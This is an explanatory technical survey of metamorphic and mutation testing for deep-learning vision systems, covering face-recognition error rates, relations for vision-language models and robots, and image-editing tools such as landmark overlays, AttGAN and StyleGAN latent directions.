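# Metamorphic and mutation testing of deep-learning vision systems: valid test images and the measurement of failure

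## Background: testing a vision system when the right answer is not recorded

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody has recorded the correct output. The tester runs a program on an input, changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relation. For a program that recognises faces or objects in photographs, the change is usually an edit to the picture, such as adding glasses to a face or darkening the sky above a road. If the edit leaves the person or object the same, the program's answer should stay the same.

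Most such programs today are deep neural networks, functions with millions of numerical parameters that engineers fit to large collections of example images. Engineers usually evaluate a network on a held-out test set of images that they did not use in training, each with a recorded right answer, or label. The network's accuracy is the share of these images on which its answer matches the label.

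That figure describes how the system behaves on images like those in the set, mixed in the same proportions. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), for a long time the standard benchmark for face recognition, has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recent systems score close to 100% on it. A tester learns little from such a score about how a system handles old passport photographs. The average age difference in LFW is 4.94 years between two pictures of the same person and 14.85 years between pictures of different people, so apparent age alone helps a system tell whether a pair matches. Researchers needed a new dataset for each condition they wanted to test. They built Cross-Age LFW, in which the two averages are 16.61 and 16.14 years, and Cross-Pose LFW, which varies the angle of the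 head.

Vision systems meet many more conditions than there are datasets to test them. *Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an automatic passport gate at an airport. Travellers differ in age, sex and ethnic background. Some wear glasses or heavy makeup or have changed their hair colour, the passport photograph may be many years old, and the camera may point from an odd angle or have dust on its lens. These conditions occur together in real use. Six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations, before anyone splits them by age or ethnic background, and a tester would want enough photographs of each combination to estimate an error rate. The EU's data protection regulation and the biometric privacy law of Illinois also restrict how anyone may collect and process images of faces.

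### The oracle problem

A tester who collects or makes more pictures still needs a way to decide whether the system's output on each one is right. Software testers call this an oracle. Often it is a stored expected answer, which the tester compares with the observed one. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes the oracle problem as the situation in which this comparison is not feasible, as with a complicated numerical simulation whose correct result is hard to predict. Without an automated oracle, a person has to check the outputs, as *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) points out.

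For everyday objects, the main difficulty is cost. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bicycle, but the tester has to pay someone to look at every photograph. Terragni (2026) makes this point about language models in *From Untestable to Testable*, noting that testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a model. He adds that teams who start from a ready-made model usually have no labelled data of their own, and the same is presumably true of a company that buys face recognition as an online service. In some tasks, even an expert may not know the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that searches a medical scan for lesions. On a realistic scan, it may not be feasible to confirm that the program's list is correct and complete.

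### Checking two outputs against each other

The standard example is a program that computes sines. Suppose it returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Few people could tell whether that is correct. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can also run the program on π − 12 and compare the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester has found a fault without knowing either true value.

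In *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe a sine program that returns 0.8415 for 57.3° and 0.8402 for 180° − 57.3°. The results should be equal, so at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. They also studied a faulty sine program that gave correct results for five angles whose sines are well known, so an ordinary test on those angles would have passed it. When they derived further inputs from the five angles using ten relations, every angle led to at least two violations, though some of the relations never exposed the fault. Satisfying such a relation is necessary for correctness but may well not be sufficient. A sine program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x), and an image classifier that labelled every picture "cat" would pass any test that checks only whether two pictures get the same label.

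The method dates from *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). They objected that testers tend to set aside tests a program has passed, even though those tests could be used to create new ones. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving linear equations. It returns the correct solution to one system of three equations, so substituting the solution back into them reveals no error. Swapping two of the equations cannot change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that none exists.

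In work on images, the existing picture is called the seed and the altered picture made from it is called a mutant. A metamorphic relation states how the outputs must relate, and a test in which it does not hold is a violation. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a system that names the person in a photograph, which should return the same name after editing software has added glasses. The tester does not need to know who the person is. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image search, where the top results for an altered query picture should belong to the same category as the original query. Someone has to think of the relation only once. Terragni observes that a single relation can then serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests, and he lists Meta, NASA and Google among the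 organisations that have used the method in practice.

Much of the difficulty of using the method on images comes from edits that change more than the tester intended. The identity for sines is a theorem, but a relation between two images depends on how the edit was made. Adding glasses does not change who a person is, but editing software may also have reshaped the eyes or smoothed away a scar, and then the two pictures may no longer show the same face. Paraphrasing can similarly shift the meaning of a sentence. When Terragni's group examined 937 violations from tests of language models by hand, only about 62% were genuine errors. A violation on an edited photograph likewise counts against the vision system only to the extent that the edit did what the tester intended.

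### What the systems return

For each picture, an image classifier computes one number per class in a fixed list. A standard formula (the softmax) usually turns these numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The system reports the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence score. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the classifier is right nine times out of ten. A mutant can also change the score without changing the class. If a picture is still classified as "cat" but its score falls from 0.91 to 0.52, whether the test has failed depends on what the tester decided to compare.

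Face recognition systems usually work differently, because the people they will meet are mostly absent from the training data and so cannot be classes. The network turns each face into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, and training arranges matters so that two pictures of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. To compare faces u and v, the system computes a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

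cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine lies between −1 and 1, but vendors may use another scale. The four face recognition applications that Zhu and colleagues tested return a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system accepts the pair of images as showing the same person.

In verification, the system compares one face with one other, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the passport photograph. In identification, it compares one face with a gallery of stored faces to find out who the person is. The relation about glasses in its original form, "same name before and after", tests identification, while comparing the seed directly with the mutant tests verification.

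Two images of the same person form a mated pair, and two images of different people form a non-mated pair. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that it wrongly rejects. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the corresponding rates for identification the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR). Identification needs separate rates because each search involves so many comparisons. At an FMR of one in a million, a search through a gallery of a million other people produces one false match on average.

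No threshold removes both errors when the scores of mated and non-mated pairs overlap. Suppose ten mated pairs score 95, 93, 91, 88, 86, 84, 79, 74, 66 and 58, and ten non-mated pairs score 71, 63, 55, 49, 42, 38, 31, 27, 20 and 12. A score equal to the threshold counts as a match, as it does under NIST's rule.

| Threshold | Non-mated pairs accepted | FMR | Mated pairs rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
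| 50 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 60 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 70 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 80 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

At a threshold of 50, the system accepts three impostors and rejects no legitimate users. Raising the threshold to 80 keeps out every impostor but rejects four legitimate users. The better threshold depends on what the system protects, since the acceptable risk of letting in a stranger is different for a bank vault and a phone.

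Real systems operate at far lower false match rates than these. In March 2026 the trade publication Biometric Update reported that an algorithm from Iris ID had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001, which means it rejected about 11 in every thousand mated pairs at a threshold that accepted one in a million non-mated pairs. The algorithm ranked 112th in that category of NIST's tests. Measuring such a low false match rate takes a very large number of comparisons. In one analysis of police mugshots, NIST ran about three million non-mated comparisons for each of six demographic groups, which would yield about three false matches per group at a rate of one in a million.

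If an edit preserves the person's identity, the seed and its mutant form a mated pair, and a rejection is a false non-match. A test suite made up only of such pairs cannot detect false matches, because a system that accepted every pair of faces would pass it. To look for false matches, the tester has to start from pictures of two different people and check that an edit to one of them, such as adding the same glasses the other person wears, does not make the system accept the pair.

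### Two uses of the word mutation, and a neighbouring technique

"Mutation" also has an older meaning in software testing. In classical mutation testing, engineers insert small bugs into a program's code, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a minus, and then run their existing tests on each altered copy. If the tests detect few of the bugs, the tests are weak. Engineers can evaluate a set of test images in the same way by altering the neural network itself, perhaps by disturbing some of its parameters, and checking whether the images reveal the difference. Each altered copy is a network mutant, and the mutation score is the share of network mutants that the test set distinguishes from the original network. A plain mutant, by contrast, is an altered photograph used to test the unchanged network. Zhu and colleagues discuss both mutation testing and this second technique, data mutation,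 which they take as an inspiration for their own method.

Adversarial attacks also alter an image to change the answer. The attacker searches for a perturbation, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a particular network go wrong. The search commonly uses the network's own gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the output. A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists and that someone with a motive could find it. It gives little idea of how often the network errs in ordinary use, because a camera is unlikely to produce that exact pattern of pixels by chance. A tester who adds glasses to 200 faces, by contrast, makes a visible change that the system will meet in ordinary use, and chooses it without using information from the network. The tester can then measure the rate of violations for that condition. Testing becomes more like an attack when the tester uses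 an algorithm to search for the edits most likely to cause a violation. This finds more faults for the same effort, but the proportion of violations no longer estimates how often glasses cause trouble at the gate.

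## Metamorphic relations: what should stay the same when an image changes

To run the glasses test automatically, a tester has to specify which pictures the editing program may alter, what the edit does, and how the system's two outputs must relate. Zhu and colleagues define each of these parts mathematically and call the method datamorphic testing. Their definitions separate the edit from the check, so a tester can use one edit with several checks.

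### The datamorphic framework

Let D be the set of inputs that a program P accepts and C the set of outputs it can return. For face identification, D contains images of faces, and C contains the names in a database plus an answer such as "unknown". A datamorphism φ turns k existing inputs and a parameter l into a new input:

φ(x₁, …, xₖ, l) ∈ D whenever V(x₁, …, xₖ, l) is true

V, the applicability condition, determines which inputs and settings the tester may use with the edit. Adding glasses takes one image, so k = 1, and l could be the style of frame. Blending two faces would take two images, so k = 2.

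A metamorphic relation must hold between the inputs x₁, …, xₖ and P's outputs if P is correct on those inputs, so a violation proves that P is wrong on at least one of them. In this form, the sine identity is "if x + y = π, then sin(x) = sin(y)", and the tester still has to find two inputs that meet the condition. This is easy with numbers, but a tester is unlikely to find two photographs of one person that differ only in a pair of glasses. A datamorphism removes the search by making the second input from the first. Zhu and colleagues call the relation a metamorphism when datamorphisms supply the extra inputs.

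The test framework consists of three finite sets: seeds, datamorphisms and metamorphisms. For the passport gate, Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing the operating conditions into normal and abnormal ones. The tester collects seeds for the normal conditions, such as recent photographs of people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds without glasses or makeup. Each abnormal condition becomes a datamorphism. If no editing tool can produce a condition, the tester has to find real photographs of it. The seeds need labels only if a datamorphism uses them.

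The relation about glasses now becomes an equation:

FaceOf(x) = FaceOf(AddGlasses(x))

Here FaceOf(x) is the name that the system returns for the photograph x. Zhu and colleagues also state the relation in words, saying that if the system recognises the person in the seed, it should still do so after the edit. This version is slightly weaker than the equation. If the system answers "unknown" for the seed and "Ana" for the mutant, the result violates the equation but not the verbal version, so the tester has to decide beforehand which to program.

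### Two older methods

The framework joins two earlier ideas. One is the metamorphic testing of Chen and colleagues, whose 1998 report includes a relation that holds only for some inputs. A program that finds shortest paths should return the same distance from x to y as from y to x. They note that this test does not apply to directed graphs, whose edges can be one-way. Some of their other tests use the program's output. For example, if the program finds a path from x to y through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. Zhu and colleagues define metamorphisms so that mutants come from the inputs alone, which excludes such tests.

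The other idea is data mutation, which Shan and Zhu described in 2009. Test inputs with a complicated structure are laborious to write from scratch, so they wrote small operators that alter existing inputs, turning a few seeds into many mutants. But as Sun, Jin and colleagues point out in *Identifying Metamorphic Relations*, data mutation doesn't address the oracle problem, because the tester still has no expected outputs for the new inputs. Their method attaches a list of candidate output relations to each operator. If the operator doubles an input number, for instance, the output might rise, fall or grow by a fixed factor. The tester keeps a candidate only if every correct version of the program would satisfy it.

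The same procedure works for pictures. The tester starts from an edit and asks what it should do to the correct output.

### What the correct output should do

*DeepRoad* (2018), which tests self-driving networks in artificial rain and snow, uses a general form for such relations:

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))

Here f_I is the edit to the input i, and f_O is the change that this edit should cause in the output of the program p. For sin(−i) = −sin(i), both functions reverse the sign.

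**Unchanged output.** In the relation about glasses, f_O leaves the output unchanged. For a system that returns a single name or class, the test only has to check that the two outputs are the same. An object detector returns a class and a bounding box for each object it finds. In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues pasted new objects into photographs, such as a cellphone near a man. The relation held only if the detector still found the man, gave him the same class, and drew a box of similar shape in a similar place. The detector may also report the phone, so the relation covers only the part of the output that concerns the man.

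**Change within a tolerance.** A network that steers a car returns an angle, and a car can safely follow a bend at slightly different angles. If the tester insisted on equality, almost every mutant would produce a violation. DeepTest, a slightly older tool that altered road pictures with blur, fog, rain and small rotations, used this rule instead:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

In this formula θ̂ᵢ is the recorded correct angle for seed i, θₜᵢ is the network's output on the mutant, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ, and lowering it exposes more faults but also gives more false alarms.

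Suppose the MSE is 4 (in squared degrees) and λ is 3. The angle predicted for the mutant may then differ from the recorded one by up to √12, or about 3.5°. If the recorded angle is 10° and the network predicts 15° for both seed and mutant, this counts as a violation even though the edit made no difference. A less accurate network with an MSE of 16 may be off by up to 6.9°, so the same two outputs would pass. DeepTest's rule also requires a label for every seed, which metamorphic testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

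*DeepRoad* compares the two outputs and counts a violation when they differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. This needs no labels, but the choice of tolerance affects how the networks compare. In artificial rain, the networks Chauffeur and Rwightman had 710 and 656 violations at a tolerance of 10°, which makes them look about equally robust. At 20° they had 175 and 92, and at 40° they had 71 and 0. A third network, Autumn, had 5,279 violations at every tolerance from 10° to 40°. Changes of more than 40° on that many frames suggest a more basic problem than poor visibility. Autumn works from the apparent motion between successive frames, and artificial rain added to each frame separately may destroy that signal.

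**Output that moves with the image.** If the tester rotates a picture, a detected box should rotate too. In a picture of height H, with positions measured from the top left corner, a quarter-turn clockwise moves the point (x, y) to (H − y, x). A box with opposite corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) should therefore end up with corners (H − y₂, x₁) and (H − y₁, x₂).

Rotations other than quarter-turns are harder to test, because most detectors draw only upright boxes. For example, if a ball has a square box, rotating the picture by 45° leaves the ball's correct box the same size. But if the tester rotates the old box and draws the smallest upright box around the result, the new box has twice the area. Testers usually measure agreement by dividing the overlap of two boxes by the total area they cover, so a perfect detector would score only 0.5. The tester has to restrict the test to quarter-turns,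 allow a generous tolerance, or work from the object's outline.

**Change in a known direction.** Sometimes the tester can predict which way the output should go but not how far. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* illustrates this with the program that looks for lesions in a medical scan. If I′ is the scan I with an extra, separate region of image attached, the program should still find everything it found before:

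detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′)

The tester does not need to know whether the added region contains lesions. But the test is weaker, because the program could report any number of nonexistent lesions in the new region without causing a violation.

### Edits that change the right answer

All these relations assume that the tester has correctly predicted the effect of the edit, but the prediction can be wrong even for ordinary edits. Flipping a photograph from left to right does not change the correct label for a cat or a bicycle. However, it reverses the letters on a shop sign, so a program that reads text should no longer return the same word. It also turns a road sign for a left turn into one for a right turn. For a steering network, the obvious relation is that mirroring the road should reverse the sign of the angle, but mirroring also puts the traffic on the other side of the road.

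Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180° turns it into a 9. A classifier that outputs "6" and then "9" is correct both times but violates the relation "same class before and after". The digits 0 and 8 keep their class under the same rotation, and a 10° rotation leaves every digit readable. Whether a rotation preserves the class depends on both the image and the angle, and the applicability condition V can take both into account.

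Writing that condition is harder than it looks. An upside-down 6 is still a valid picture of a digit, so it belongs to D, which is all the definition of a datamorphism requires. Zhu and colleagues' definition of a metamorphism has no condition of its own. The tester therefore has to exclude 6s and 9s in V, which means somebody has to supply the labels that the method was meant to do without. Limiting the angle of rotation avoids this but leaves upside-down digits untested, and there is no exact angle at which a 6 stops being a 6.

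The difficulty with glasses at the border comes from the gate's rules, not the picture. Zhu and colleagues call the edit inapplicable because automated passport control requires travellers to remove anything that obscures the face. Later in the report, they list glasses among the abnormal conditions that a test of the gate should cover, since some travellers will keep them on. The two statements are compatible once the tester decides what the gate should do. If it should ask the traveller to take the glasses off, a correct gate returns a name for the seed and a request for the mutant, which the equation counts as a violation. A better relation would accept either the same name or the request for the mutant, and reject any other name.

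### Passing the test and still being wrong

Even when a relation is valid for every seed, satisfying it is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as with the sine identity. Suppose x shows Ana and the edit has kept her identity.

| Output on the seed | Output on the mutant | Relation | Outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | holds | none |
| Ana | Ben | violated | mutant |
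| Ben | Ana | violated | seed |
| Ben | Carla | violated | both |
| Ben | Ben | holds | both |

In the last row, the system is wrong both times but passes. A system that has confused the two people in its database may do this on every picture of Ana, and adding glasses to more pictures will not expose the error.

One partial remedy is to check several relations. *Morphy* (Zhu, Bayley and colleagues, 2019), a software tool for datamorphic testing, treats each metamorphism as a partial condition and stores a separate pass or fail for every one. Including relations that require the output to change also helps. The classifier that labels everything "cat" fails when the tester replaces the cat in the picture with a dog and expects a new label.

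*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* uses both kinds of relation. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple" and returns motor commands for a robot arm. In three of the study's relations, the arm's path should stay nearly the same after the tester replaces the verb with a synonym, adds an object well away from the target, or changes the lighting. In another, the tester changes the instruction to "don't pick the apple", and the path should change by at least a set amount. In the last, the tester moves the target by a distance ‖Δp‖, and the path should change by between α‖Δp‖ and β‖Δp‖, so the test fails if the arm ignores the move or overreacts to it.

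The experiment covered five models, two simulated robots and four tasks. It started from 1,864 runs in which the robot had completed its task and derived five new runs from each, 9,320 in all. Because the simulator records where every object ends up, a conventional oracle could also judge whether each new run completed the task. This gives a rare chance to count the failures that the relations missed.

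| Tolerance for the path | Violation, task failed | Violation, task completed | No violation, task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,655 | 3,527 | 640 |
| 0.2 m | 2,519 | 1,991 | 1,776 |
| 0.3 m | 1,418 | 882 | 2,877 |

The conventional oracle found 4,295 failed tasks, or 46% of the new runs. The relations missed 15% of these failures at the strictest tolerance and 67% at the loosest. They can miss a failure when the arm follows almost the same path as before but fails to grip the apple.

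Many violations were to be expected at 0.1 m. The researchers chose the three tolerances from the spread of distances in preliminary runs, and 0.1 m was around the 20th percentile, so most pairs of paths would differ by more. The task failed in 51% of runs with a violation at that tolerance, only slightly more than the 46% among all runs. At 0.3 m the share was 62%. Still, some violations in completed tasks pointed to real defects that the conventional oracle could not detect, such as collisions, unsteady movements and needless detours.

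### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and returns an answer, such as a list of the objects in view. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues tested two of these models for robots that collect trash from the seabed. They worked with DNV, which certifies ships and other maritime systems. They prompted each model to list and count the animals, plants, man-made objects and trash in an underwater photograph.

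The researchers used six edits that should leave a model's output unchanged. These were rotation by up to 5° in either direction, zoom by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, a contrast adjustment, a slight loss of resolution, a slant, and a sideways shift of up to 3%. A mutant could combine any of the six. The seeds were 30 photographs that one of the models, BLIP, had classified correctly. BLIP returned counts, and a change of one in any category was a violation. The other model, CLIP, returned confidence scores, for which they tried thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

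When Yousaf and colleagues picked edits and settings at random, a single edit changed BLIP's counts in 37.8% of attempts, and all six together did so in 58.8%. For CLIP, the threshold for counting a change in confidence mattered far more than the number of edits. A single edit moved some confidence score by at least 1 point in 42.9% of attempts, by at least 3 points in 1.8%, and practically never by 5. They also used a genetic algorithm to search for the smallest edits with the largest effect on the output. Of the single edits it found, 92.8% changed BLIP's counts. That figure indicates how easily someone can find a harmful edit, but not how often a robot would encounter one.

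It is also unclear how many of these violations were mistakes by the model. Zoom alone accounted for 38.1% of the violations that the algorithm found in BLIP. If the picture keeps its size, zooming in by a factor of 1.3 leaves only 59% of the original scene in view, so a fish near the edge drops out and the correct count falls. The study limited the size of the edits to preserve each picture's meaning, but it did not check each mutant to see whether the correct answer had changed.

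Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTEST*, made that check part of the test. They write A(s) for the set of correct answers to an input s, which consists of a picture and a text. For a seed s₀ and a model M, their relation is:

if A(s) = A(s₀), then M(s) ∈ A(s₀)

The condition on the left depends on how the picture and the text relate, so a tester cannot establish it by looking at the edit alone. Changing the colour of a tennis court does not matter if the question is how many people are playing, but it does if the question is about the court. Duan and colleagues therefore treat a changed output only as a candidate failure. A separate vision-language model first judges whether the mutant still has the seed's answer, without seeing the output of the model under test, and only then judges whether that output is wrong.

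Duan and colleagues edited pictures, text or both on three tasks: matching captions to pictures, judging statements about pairs of pictures, and answering questions. In the main experiment, on models built for these tasks, a judge model confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 candidates as failures. In 14.8%, the edit had changed the right answer. Most of the rest were meaningless inputs, cases the judge could not decide, or correct answers in different words. Edits to the picture alone had the highest confirmation rates, from 86% to 92% depending on the model and task. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge in 89% to 95% of cases. The judge may make some of the same mistakes as the models it assesses, though it comes from a different model family.

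To find failures that only a combination of edits causes, Duan and colleagues ran four versions of each test: the seed, the picture edit alone, the text edit alone, and both edits together. In one example, the picture shows brown doughnuts. The picture edit shifts their shading slightly, and the text edit turns "What color are the donuts?" into "Which color do these donuts have?" The model answered "brown" to the first three versions and "yellow" to the fourth. The researchers also found such failures in general-purpose models, at rates of 112 to 250 per 1,000 combined inputs across two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL and two small commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The larger Qwen model had 20% to 29% fewer such failures than the smaller one.

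The four versions also show that edits that are safe alone may not be safe together. In 8.3% of the combined candidates from the main experiment, each edit alone preserved the right answer but the two together changed it. A tester who has approved "add glasses" and "add a beard" separately therefore still has to check faces with both.

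## How the altered images are made

Before approving an edit, a tester needs to know how the editing tool changes the picture. To add glasses, for example, a program may paste a drawing of a frame over the eyes, or a neural network may redraw the whole face. Pasting leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, but the glasses can look stuck on. A redrawn face may look natural but have other, unrequested differences from the seed image.

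### Changes to pixels and geometry

The simplest generators apply a formula to the whole picture. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. Photometric edits change the values and leave the pixels in place. To adjust brightness or contrast, for example, a program can replace each value v with

v′ = min(255, max(0, c·v + b))

where the tester chooses c and b. Even this can destroy information. With c = 1.5 and b = 0, values of 180 and 240 both become 255, so a faint pattern on a pale shirt disappears, and darkening the picture again will not bring it back.

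Geometric edits move the pixels. Rotations, shifts and slants are all affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel:

(x′, y′) = (a₁x + a₂y + a₃, a₄x + a₅y + a₆)

Rotating an image leaves empty corners that the program fills, often with black. Most of the rotated positions also fall between pixels, so the program averages neighbouring values, which softens the picture slightly.

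Other edits in this family add noise or apply a filter. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels white or black. Motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of nearby pixels along a line, to imitate a moving camera.

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* lists 50 techniques from research papers, ranging from these simple edits to generative networks. Researchers developed many of them to enlarge training sets, and some make poor tests. Erasing a random patch may remove the object that the label refers to. MixUp blends two photographs pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion, so a relation that requires the class to stay the same does not apply.

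Formula-based edits need little computation and are repeatable, and the tester can report their exact settings. But they cannot put glasses on a face, and they ignore what the picture shows. A filter that whitens every pixel equally fades a nearby car as much as a distant hill, although real fog hides the hill first. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *DILLEMA* that DeepTest's changes of brightness, rotation and blur reproduce the behaviour of camera sensors but not realistic changes in the surroundings.

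### Overlays placed by facial landmarks

To add an object to a face, a program first runs a landmark detector, a network that locates fixed points such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the outline of the jaw. The program then scales, rotates and shifts a prepared drawing until the drawing's reference points line up with those in the photograph.

Two points are enough for a pair of glasses. Suppose the drawing has its eye centres 200 pixels apart on a level line, and the detector finds the eyes in the photograph at (100, 120) and (160, 128). These are 60.5 pixels apart, on a line tilted by 7.6°. The program shrinks the drawing to 30% of its size, tilts it by 7.6° and moves it into place. It then combines the two pictures:

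new pixel = α · drawing + (1 − α) · photograph

The opacity α is 1 on the frame, between 0 and 1 on a tinted lens, and 0 outside the glasses. The photograph is unchanged where α is 0, so the tester knows which pixels the edit has altered.

Overlays work for things that sit on top of a face, such as glasses, some makeup, or the masks that NIST drew on existing photographs. They cannot open a mouth or make someone look older. They also cannot remove glasses, because the photograph does not show the skin behind the frame. A flat drawing casts no shadow, does not turn with the head, and stays sharp on a blurred photograph. If the detector misplaces an eye, the glasses end up on the cheek. This is most likely when the picture is dark or the head is turned, which are often the conditions the tester cares about.

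Zhu and colleagues made their first examples with YouCam, a phone app, adding glasses, sunglasses and makeup and changing a hairstyle. They had to operate the app by hand, so for their experiment on 200 faces they switched to a neural network called AttGAN.

### Attribute editing with AttGAN

AttGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator's parameters to make the discriminator's task harder, so the generator's pictures become more realistic.

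In *AttGAN*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) set out to build a single network that could edit 13 attributes of a face, including hair colour, baldness, glasses, facial hair, an open mouth, pale skin, gender and age. Pairs of photographs that differ only in the edited attribute would be the obvious training data, but they hardly exist. The researchers instead used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled with which of 40 attributes it shows.

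The generator has two parts. An encoder turns the photograph x into a latent representation, a compact set of numbers from which a decoder can redraw it. The decoder takes these numbers together with a list b of the attributes that the new picture should have:

x_b = G_dec(G_enc(x), b)

Each entry of b is 1 if its attribute should be present and 0 if not. To add glasses, the tester changes the glasses entry from 0 to 1 and leaves the other twelve unchanged.

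Three penalties guide the training. An attribute classifier, which learns from the real photographs and their labels, estimates the attributes of the edited picture, and the generator incurs a penalty where they differ from b. The discriminator supplies another penalty if the picture looks artificial. Finally, when b lists the attributes that the photograph already has, the output should be the photograph itself, so the reconstruction loss measures the average difference between their pixels. The generator minimises a weighted sum:

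L = 100 · L_reconstruction + 10 · L_attributes + L_adversarial

The weights bring the three terms to a similar size. He and colleagues trained versions with one term missing. Without the attribute term, the network reproduced its input. Without the adversarial term, it almost reproduced its input but added some noise. They suspect that the noise fooled the attribute classifier, as in an adversarial attack, and so kept the penalty low without a visible edit. Without the reconstruction term, the requested attributes appeared, but the faces often became those of other people.

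The reconstruction loss applies only when nothing is supposed to change. For a real edit, there is no correct picture to compare with, and no term in the formula measures whether the face still belongs to the same person. He et al. suggest that the ability to preserve details carries over from reconstruction to editing because the two tasks are similar and one network learns both at once. Their examples look convincing, but they don't guarantee that an edit will preserve the details of a particular face.

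Attribute editors can also change attributes the tester did not request, because some attributes occur together in the training photographs. VAE/GAN, an older method, computes the average latent representation of faces with blond hair and of faces without it, then adds the difference to the representation of a new face. Most blond people in the training set are women, so the difference also contains female features. In the published comparison, VAE/GAN made all three men look like women when it turned their hair blond. Two other methods made women look like men when adding a moustache. AttGAN made neither mistake in these examples, but it changed unrequested attributes slightly more often than StarGAN, a similar network.

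The decoder redraws the entire picture, including the background, so skin texture and small marks can change even if the only requested edit is to add glasses. The network also fails on some large edits, such as making someone with a lot of hair bald. It trains on attributes that are either present or absent but also accepts values in between, which make the edit appear gradually. The basic version does not let the tester choose the glasses frame. An extension sorts each attribute into styles, such as a fringe that falls to the left or the right, but the network finds these styles itself and the tester can only pick from them.

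Zhu and colleagues describe AttGAN's edits as inverting an attribute, so "moustache" adds a moustache to some faces and removes it from others, and an average over all 200 faces combines additions and removals. They drew their seed images at random from CelebA, most of which He and colleagues had used to train AttGAN, so it may edit a tester's own photographs less well.

Other GANs translate whole scenes, for instance from summer to winter. CycleGAN learns this from two collections of photographs that need not show the same places. One generator turns summer into winter and another turns winter into summer. Training penalizes any difference between a picture and the version converted to the other season and back. This penalty discourages the generators from rearranging the scene. But Baresi and colleagues point out that testers who use GANs this way need a new dataset and new training for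 every condition.

### Directions in a latent space and the strength of an edit

StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces detailed faces, has no list of attributes to set. It turns a list of random numbers into a second list, w, and draws a face from w. Researchers found that a flat boundary in the space of all such lists often separates, say, smiling faces from neutral ones. Moving w at right angles to the boundary therefore changes the smile, ideally without changing much else:

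w′ = w + d·n

Here n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, with length 1, and d is the distance to move. Researchers find the boundary for an attribute by fitting a linear classifier to lists from both groups. InterfaceGAN, a widely used version of the method, uses randomly generated faces that another network has labelled. If the direction for pose also has a component along the direction for age, the method can subtract that component so that turning the head does not make the person look older.

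This procedure gives the direction but not a sensible value of d. If d is too small, the edit is invisible, and if it is too large, the face becomes distorted or turns into someone else. A person usually has to look at the results and choose d, which is impractical for thousands of mutants.

Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, instead took the scale from real photographs in Multi-PIE, a dataset that records the pose, lighting and expression in each picture. They searched for the w that most closely reproduces each photograph. They then fitted the boundaries to these values of w and measured how far each group lay from its boundary on average.

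Suppose faces lit from the left lie 3 units from the boundary on average, and faces lit from the right lie 4 units from it. The method uses the larger distance to set the range, so nobody has to set it by inspecting images. It first moves a new face onto the boundary, which makes the lighting roughly frontal, and then spaces the variations evenly from −4 to 4. Five variations would have d = −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

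An average distance may still be too large for a particular face. Colbois and colleagues looked at the turned heads that a recognition system rejected most firmly, and found some whose facial details had changed so much that they might no longer show the same person. They suspect that StyleGAN2's training photographs contain too few faces at extreme angles, which no choice of d can make up for.

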